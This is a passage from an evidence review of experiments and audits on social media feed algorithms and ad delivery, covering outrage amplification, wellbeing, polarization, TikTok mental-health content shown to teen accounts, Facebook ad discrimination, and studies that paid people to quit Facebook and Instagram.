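Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether Twitter's users wanted what its algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the engagement-based feed would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in a mixed order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

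| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm picked also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) and left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents (0.17). Readers felt slightly sadder and more anxious, but slightly happier too, so the algorithm seems to have picked more emotional tweets of every kind.

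Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the engagement-based feed. Yet Milli's participants barely preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ for the same people reading the same posts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because rating twenty tweets in a row for a survey is not much like scrolling.

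Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were happier, less angry and less hostile than the tweets the algorithm chose. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, apparently because people object to insults mainly when their own side is the target. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that readers would welcome. Even with twenty, choosing the less hostile of equally wanted tweets greatly reduced attacks on opponents without making the feed more one-sided.

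Later experiments also found that algorithms promote provocative material. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets outsiders build feeds. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University built three and randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users to one for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards.

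*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred users would have seen in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. The algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 21.5% more from entertainment accounts.

#### The dispute over Facebook's feed in 2020

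The results from Facebook and Instagram were more mixed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content and more content from politically moderate friends. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's algorithm appeared to reduce users' exposure to misinformation.

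Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. After the election, the company introduced temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Those measures reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which the control group used. Readers of the original paper could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed would.

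The criticism is a serious problem for any claim about what the algorithm normally shows, but it matters less for the other findings of Guess and colleagues, such as the fall in time spent. It also suggests that Meta can reduce misinformation by changing its ranking when it wants to. Independent researchers would have faced the same problem, since a platform can alter its algorithm during anyone's experiment without telling them.

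### Mood and wellbeing

A feed that briefly makes people angry does not necessarily make their lives worse. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) measured feelings both in the moment and over a week. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and saw at least some political posts. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

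The researchers' browser extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. People rated their current feelings from 0 to 100 in small surveys inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points and their sadness 3.7 points lower than the control group did. Among those who saw more, anger rose by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Calm and excitement didn't change.

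When the experiment ended, Piccardi and colleagues asked people how often they had felt various emotions while using social media over the past week. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, so the extra anger, though real, seems to have been brief.

Longer experiments have not found lasting effects on wellbeing either. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and asked about their life satisfaction before and after. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on lowered wellbeing by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, though the data are also consistent with a slight improvement or a fall of about 0.1. The result is more precise for people who had been using the algorithm. Switching it off is unlikely to have improved their wellbeing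 by more than about 0.03 standard deviations on average.

The largest and longest of these experiments tested other ways of ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, installed an extension on the computers of 9,386 Americans that altered Facebook, X and Reddit for six months from September 2024. People in the control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

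- One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with political posts likely to interest supporters of both parties.
- One added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, but they made people's reported experiences of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. That decline came mainly from the alternatives that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news is often depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

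Brady's team got a better result on Bluesky with its third feed, which gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. After the election, users of this feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. A well-intended change to a feed's objective can evidently make the feed either more or less pleasant.

These results are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking alone does large harm to the average adult. They provide very little evidence about teenagers, the subject of the most worrying company documents. Participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues averaged about 50 years old. Everyone in these experiments also kept using the platforms, so the results can't show the overall effect of using an app. Researchers study that by having people stop or cut down.

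### Political attitudes

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Guess and colleagues found that three months of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on affective polarization, political knowledge or polarization on the issues.

Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization, but they found that switching to X's algorithm changed opinions about current events. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched later called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, unfavourably. Switching the algorithm off changed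 none of these opinions.

The accounts people follow may explain this result. X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. People who then turned off the algorithm would still see many of those posts.

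If the same thing happens on Facebook, the lack of an effect there in 2020 may mean only that the algorithm had already influenced users before the experiment began. This is plausible but unproven. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment may also have been easier to influence than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but couldn't adjust for personality.

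Showing people more or fewer posts of certain kinds seems to change how they feel about political parties. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts later rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Stray's five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees on average. That is a small change for any one person, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's growth in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

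### Time, ads and revenue

Engagement ranking increases engagement, as companies intend. Guess and colleagues found that people moved to chronological feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. On X, switching the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched off, though this could have been due to chance.

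Few companies would consider abandoning ranking altogether, so it is more useful to ask what they would lose by removing the worst posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this with 742 people in 2022, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube if software predicted that at least three in ten readers would call them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. It hid about 7% of the text items participants would have seen.

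People in the group with hidden posts spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook than the control group, or 9.2% less. They saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. At average ad prices, the two companies lost about $440 over the six weeks across all the users. The same people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

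A platform that removes toxic posts when its competitors don't loses user time and ad revenue, and some of that time goes to those competitors. This gives some support to managers who cite competition as a reason to be cautious about removing such posts.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to check whether people who spent less time on a cleaner Facebook liked it less, as the revealed-preference view implies. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read more posts like these. There were signs that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the payment they wanted, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining.

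Clicks therefore don't distinguish a post people enjoy from one they would want to be paid to read. The hateful post resembles the "moreish" items in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, except that people find it hard to ignore rather than hard to put down. The evidence for the difference in payment is only suggestive, though, and rests on a few example posts.

Improving a feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it. Stray's alternative rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Four of the five appeared to raise time on X, all but the one that favoured political posts with appeal to both parties. X's managers may therefore have been able to make the feed less divisive and also hold people's attention longer. Facebook's ranking seems closer than X's to the point where any change would reduce the time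 people spend.

Some experiments are too small to show whether changing the feed would hurt a company commercially. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported that reducing hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement. But participants who were shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a difference of about a sixth. With a few hundred people in each group, that could be due to chance. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a test large enough to find out, and it would care about much smaller losses.

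### Why the results differ

In a commentary on Piccardi's work, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write, "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok" (Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*). They add that findings about Twitter from four years ago may not apply to X today. X replaced its ranking model in January 2026, so every experiment on X described here tested an older system. The owner's preferences and the news of the day can affect results, and most of these experiments took place around American elections.

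An experiment's results also depend on what it compares. Moving people to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook in 2020, it removed some incivility but added political content and untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have had opposite effects on attitudes that cancelled out. Piccardi's extension changed only the number of hostile posts, which makes an effect easier to find and explain.

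The timing of survey questions matters particularly for mood. Milli's participants described their feelings straight after reading each tweet, and Piccardi's surveys appeared in the feed itself. Both studies found clear effects, while surveys that asked about the past week or life in general found little or no effect. An evening of irritating posts can easily change the answer to "how angry are you now?" without changing the answer to "how satisfied are you with your life?", which also depends on a person's job, health and marriage. Momentary anger still matters, because people who use the app daily experience it every day.

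The effect of an experiment's length is harder to judge. Piccardi's ten-day experiment produced a larger political effect than Stray's six-month one, but the researchers changed different things on different platforms. Piccardi's estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.1 degrees, so the two results may be consistent.

Researchers who use browser extensions probably underestimate the effects of changing a feed, because the extensions work on computers and most people use social media on phones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited heavy computer users, but these participants still did about 40% of their Twitter and Facebook browsing elsewhere, where they saw the ordinary feed.

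### What a trial on individuals misses

An experiment on a few thousand volunteers, like an A/B test on 1% of users, can't show how creators would respond if the ranking changed for everyone.

People on a chronological feed still see posts by creators who have learned to write for the algorithm, and they still follow accounts that the algorithm once recommended. The difference between a chronological feed and an engagement-ranked one is therefore likely to be smaller than the difference between a world with engagement ranking and one without it.

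Friends influence each other too. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Their friends would have seen those milder posts and perhaps replied more mildly. Most of the friends weren't in the experiment, so its results leave out nearly all of this effect on friends. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, both for this reason and because creators would adapt. That seems likely, but creators might also find new ways to exploit the new ranking, and people who enjoy heated arguments might move to another platform.

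Participants also drop out. Stray's team received 16,823 responses to its first survey, 5,700 to the one before the election and 3,739 to the last. The characteristics the team checked did not differ significantly between people who dropped out and people who stayed, but smaller samples still make slow changes harder to detect.

Averages hide harm to small groups in these experiments, just as they do in company tests. If a ranking system lowered the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation, a serious decline, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Even with more than 9,000 people, Stray and colleagues could distinguish survey effects from chance only if they were at least about three times that size.

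## Outside audits of feeds and advertisements

The experiments on feeds provide little evidence about depressed teenagers, and it would be unethical to steer a depressed 13-year-old towards videos about suicide to study the effects. Researchers can instead open an account for a fictional 13-year-old, linger on sad videos, and record what the platform shows next.

### How outsiders test a platform

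In a sock-puppet audit, researchers control everything an artificial account does. If two sets of accounts differ only in what they watch, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from the watching. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, points out that no real person's habits affect the results, so researchers can see how the system behaves by default. But they can't learn from the audit how many real people behave like the artificial accounts.

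In data donation, users request a copy of their own records from a platform and pass it to researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) describes a system that lets TikTok users anonymise their records before donating them. It argues for this method on the grounds that automated accounts lack the authenticity and variety of real ones. However, donated records show what someone saw, but not what they would have seen if they had behaved differently. People willing to share their viewing history may also differ from other users.

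Researchers can study advertising by buying two ads that differ in one respect, such as the picture, and giving them the same budget and target audience. The platform tells advertisers roughly who saw each ad. If one ad reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the advertiser's targeting can't explain the difference.

Platforms make some audits difficult. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes the measures its bots needed to get past TikTok's bot detection. YouTube's data interface once made audits fairly easy but no longer supports them. Facebook's terms forbid automated data collection, even by a user who has agreed to take part in a study. EU law now gives researchers a right to some platform data, which may reduce the need for workarounds.

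### Sad videos on TikTok

Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a test with three TikTok accounts in France, all registered as 13-year-olds. In July and August 2025, a researcher watched any video about sadness or mental health twice, skipped everything else, and didn't like, share or follow anything.

All three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Within 20 minutes, nearly every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours. None of the videos appeared to come from mental health professionals or support organisations. TikTok said in a 2024 risk assessment that it prevents concentrated runs of videos on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty found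 no sign of this in the three feeds.

Few teenagers watch so single-mindedly, and Amnesty accepts that the test doesn't fully represent real behaviour. It also ran a milder, automated test, in which new accounts replayed parts of one original account's viewing history. Sad videos made up almost 13% of TikTok's next recommendations when they were 4.9% of what an account had watched, and 16% when they were 7.6%. Some of these videos might have appeared anyway, since TikTok shows new accounts sad videos from the start, but that wouldn't explain why the share rose with sad viewing. The effect was weaker for videos about self-harm and suicide. Amnesty used only 12 automated accounts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

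TikTok did not comment on these findings before publication. In reply to a letter in March 2025, it had listed its wellbeing measures. Amnesty International said most of them were already in place in 2023, when it ran similar tests and found that videos about mental health struggles took up more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes.

A larger audit found a less extreme effect. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new accounts for the first week of January 2026. Half began with searches that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half with searches for help, such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day, and a language model identified which videos were about mental health.

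Accounts that watched these videos for an extra 25 seconds soon had feeds with about 45% mental health videos. The share was 11–13% for accounts that skipped them and 16–20% for accounts that watched everything briefly. The initial search had little effect on the number of mental health videos but affected the mix. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while the opposite was true for those that had expressed distress. Potentially harmful videos continued to appear in every group.

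The "potentially harmful" category was broad. Its largest parts were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity" (relentless cheerfulness that dismisses real distress), but it also included videos about suicide and self-harm. Jamie and colleagues checked the labels against a person's judgement and found them only moderately accurate.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, even for users who then avoid the subject. Their design can't establish this because every account made such a search, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 11–20% a new user would have seen without searching.

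The audit shows that skipping works to some extent, but it protects only people who skip, and someone who is depressed may well find sad videos hard to skip. TikTok also has a "Not Interested" button, which many users believe does little. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of such controls in the mobile app, cautions that a button can have a measurable effect and still do much less than users expect.

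*AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian centre for children and adolescents with eating disorders. Of these, 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited videos promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle, and 59% said its videos had lowered their self-esteem. The patients had no way of knowing why TikTok showed them particular videos. An earlier interest in dieting might have led the system to recommend the videos about eating disorders, much as the sock puppets' viewing did.

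### What real users' records add

Donated records suggest that TikTok follows past behaviour closely but not exclusively. According to *AutoLike*, a study of real users' data found that 30% to 50% of the videos TikTok recommended were personalised, and that likes and follows led to the most personalisation. The other recommendations could include popular videos and tests of new interests. Even the accounts that Jamie and colleagues trained to linger on mental health videos received videos on other subjects more than half the time.

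More recent work cited by Jamie and colleagues identifies watch time as the main influence on the feed. TikTok may have changed its system, or the studies may have measured different things. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results stayed valid only briefly. A bad result from two years ago is therefore a reason to repeat the audit.

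Donated records may also be incomplete. When Amnesty exported the histories of its automated accounts, 10–15% of the videos they had watched were missing, and it couldn't determine why. An ordinary donor couldn't detect such a gap.

### YouTube and the counterfactual bots

Early sock-puppet audits of YouTube found that accounts that only followed recommendations reached increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. Studies of real people's browsing found that viewers of extreme videos often reached them from other websites, and that their viewing didn't become more extreme during long sessions.

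Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage.

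The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderate it. The claim about moderation is well supported for political videos on desktop computers at the time of the study. The claim about preferences is less secure, because the real viewers had also been choosing from YouTube's suggestions, perhaps for years. The experiment shows that the recommender system would have led them to milder videos from that point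 on, but not how they acquired their tastes.

The study also can't show whether YouTube used to be worse. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this had cut the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, but outsiders can't rebuild the old system to check.

### The amplification paradox

Recommendations don't account for most extreme viewing, even if following them leads to extreme videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation for this paradox based on a simulation.

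The simulated service has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Each item has a "utility" for each user, which is how much it appeals to them. Centrist items appeal to many people, while far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few. The recommender system suggests items that similar users have chosen.

In the first simulation, users pick from the suggestions at random, as a simple bot would. Wherever they start, they see more and more items from the two extremes. For a user who starts with one far-right item, the far-right share of suggestions rises from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so even this increase is modest.

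In the second simulation, users are more likely to pick items that appeal to them. Centrists now rarely see or choose extreme items, because they pass over the few that the system suggests and the system learns from their choices. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare what each user watches with what the same user would pick from the whole catalogue without recommendations. If a user would choose far-right items 10% of the time on his own, a rise to 15% with recommendations means the system has amplified them for him, and a fall to 5% means it has reduced them. In the simulation, no group of users chooses extreme items more often with recommendations than without them.

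Studies using bots and studies of real users can produce different results because bots accept suggestions that most people would ignore. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say their model shows that this explanation is possible but does not realistically represent YouTube. They tested only one set of parameters, and the simulated users' tastes never change.

The explanation is less reassuring for the TikTok audits. A cheerful teenager will probably skip the sad videos and see fewer of them, but a depressed teenager may behave much like Amnesty's account. Sad videos appeal to that teenager, so they have high "utility" in the model. A feed full of them might therefore not count as amplification, even if it was very bad for the teenager.

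### Job and housing ads

Audits with paired ads avoid the problem of unrealistic users, because the ads go to real people. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They targeted ads for different jobs at the same audience and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others with the same settings reached one that was about 51% Black.

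This can happen if the system predicts that men are more likely to click on a lumber ad, because the ad then wins more of the auctions to reach men. To test whether the skew came from such predictions or from users' reactions to the ad, Ali, Korolova and colleagues used pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, though software could still read them. Delivery still varied with the hidden picture, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images.

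Competition between advertisers also affects who sees an ad. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high budget. This is likely because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a low-budget ad loses those auctions.

A woman who would have applied for a lumber job can't do so if she never sees the ad, even if the system only predicts who is interested. US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. The paired ads provided some evidence, although they can't show how often ordinary job and housing ads have the same problem.

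*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the later replications. Further paired tests found skewed delivery of job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law. Another audit found that bias persisted in the tools that find people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, including a version that Facebook had modified under a 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups.

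### The 2022 settlement and its remedy

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, an amount it now earns from advertising in about 15 seconds. The more important terms required Meta to stop using one of its audience-finding tools for housing ads and to build a system that would deliver them more evenly. Meta launched this Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023, and *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend it to job and credit ads.

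For each ad, the system compares two sets of proportions. One is each group's share of all the ads recently shown to people who were eligible to see this ad. The other is the group's share of the times this ad was shown. Meta asks users their gender but estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The settlement defines "variance" as half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × (|e₁ − d₁| + |e₂ − d₂| + …)

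Here, e is a group's share of eligible people and d is its share of the ad's actual showings. If men are 50% of eligible people but receive 40% of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the two shares closer together. Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, the variance by sex must be 10% or less for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race must be 10% or less for 81%.

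Imana and colleagues point out several ways to meet these targets without helping many people. The formula counts showings, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a perfect score for gender. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Using public data on political ads as a guide, they calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would leave 79% of showings uncorrected. They don't report that Meta has done this. An outside reviewer checks compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the data.

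The researchers also tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads. In each pair, they declared one ad to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. The ads were for products such as golf and hair care, because an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15. These figures may make the system look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers couldn't see Meta's target proportions and had to estimate them from the corrected ads. But in the hair-care tests, the Black share of the audience fell from 60–65% to 43–44%, a change that doesn't depend on the estimates.

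Making delivery fairer reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.8% on average and raised the average price of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six hair-care tests, the system reduced inequality partly by showing the ad less to both of the groups being compared. An alternative the researchers tried, based on splitting the ad's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

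The system corrected the ad's audience much less where the law didn't require it to. When the researchers declared the same hair-care ad to be a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, close to the result with no correction. Court oversight of the housing system was due to run until 27 June 2026.

### Who sees scam, gambling and diet ads

For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recruited 132 Americans to use a browser extension that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds for three months each. The researchers and their assistants labelled more than 32,000 of these ads by hand. They classed an ad as problematic if it was deceptive or clickbait, appeared to break Facebook's rules, or concerned a sensitive subject such as loans, gambling, weight loss or alcohol. In surveys, participants disliked about half of the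 deceptive ads, compared with 29% of ordinary ones.

Problematic ads made up about 10% of the ads the typical participant saw, but more than three times that for some. Deceptive ads were the most concentrated, with 36 of the 132 participants receiving 80% of them. The share of problematic ads was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones.

Advertisers caused some of this difference by choosing older audiences. To isolate Facebook's part, the researchers looked only at ads whose advertisers had accepted the default audience of all American adults. A gap of 7.7 points between older and younger people remained. Hispanic participants also saw more deceptive ads, by 2.8 points. Facebook's auction must have produced these differences, though the study doesn't show whether the cause was Facebook's predictions about who would click or competition from other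 advertisers for younger users. Leaked Meta documents suggest that predictions play a part, since people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them.

Gambling, diet and alcohol ads were too few to study separately. Together they made up 2.1% of the labelled ads and weren't shown significantly more often to any age group, sex or ethnic group. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who can't stop gambling could be of any age or sex. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with a history of dieting or eating disorders reported emotional and physical harm from weight-loss ads.

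About a quarter of the ads in this group used "lookalike" audiences, for which an advertiser supplies a list of people and Facebook finds others who resemble them. If a casino supplies a list of its most frequent customers, the software may find people who also struggle to stop gambling. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need ad records from people already known to have gambling or eating problems.

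## Experiments on using less, surveys and health data

An app's overall effect on people can be better or worse than the effect of its ranking alone. To test the app as a whole, researchers pay some users to leave it and compare them with users who stay.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarized. In a sample of 1,637, deactivation improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations.

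Participants continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the payment people would accept to deactivate it fell by 14%. Some had apparently overestimated how much they would miss it.

Two of these researchers later worked with Meta on a test about 20 times as large. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the app for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups knew the study was about leaving an app.

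The longer break from Facebook improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram improved them by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

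The survey asked how often people had felt happy over the past four weeks, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time". If about eight people in every hundred moved up one answer, say from "sometimes" to "often", and nobody else changed, average happiness would rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. Leaving Facebook had about two-thirds of that effect. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook on the overall index.

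The average effect was 0.11 across seven earlier experiments in which people stayed off social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and both extremes came from studies of about 150 people, too few to measure an effect of this size reliably.

The effects also seem to differ between users. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, while the estimates for everyone else were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. People over 35 benefited most from leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so other researchers need to repeat them. Heavy users did not gain significantly more than light users, which weakens the idea that the harm comes simply from time spent.

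Phone records showed that other apps took up about three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook and essentially all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with other apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and gives little idea of what would happen if people spent less time on their phones. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and all of them were adults. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that most studies use American and Western European samples and announces plans for a global study.

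#### Meta's own test

In 2020, Meta ran a test called Project Mercury with the survey company Nielsen. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the test, drawing on a filing by American school districts that are suing Meta. According to internal documents, a week without Facebook left people with "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

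Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed, according to The American Bazaar. Its spokesman Andy Stone argued that such studies reflect what people already believed about Facebook, as Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta*. The objection is reasonable because participants know they have left Facebook, and someone who has read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say so. Giving everyone a week off, as in the 2020 election experiment, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

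Mercury adds little to the published estimates because the quoted finding gives the direction of the change in people's feelings but not its size. If the school districts' account is right, Mercury is more useful as evidence of how Meta treated an unwelcome result.

### Using an app more than one meant to

If real people are like the divided users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, some should want a tool that stops them scrolling. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered people such a tool.

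Economists call something addictive if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow (habit formation) and they use it more than they would have chosen in advance (a lack of self-control). Psychiatrists have not agreed that social media addiction exists, and the standard American manual of mental disorders doesn't list it.

Allcott and colleagues used a phone app to track how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test whether use was habit-forming, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

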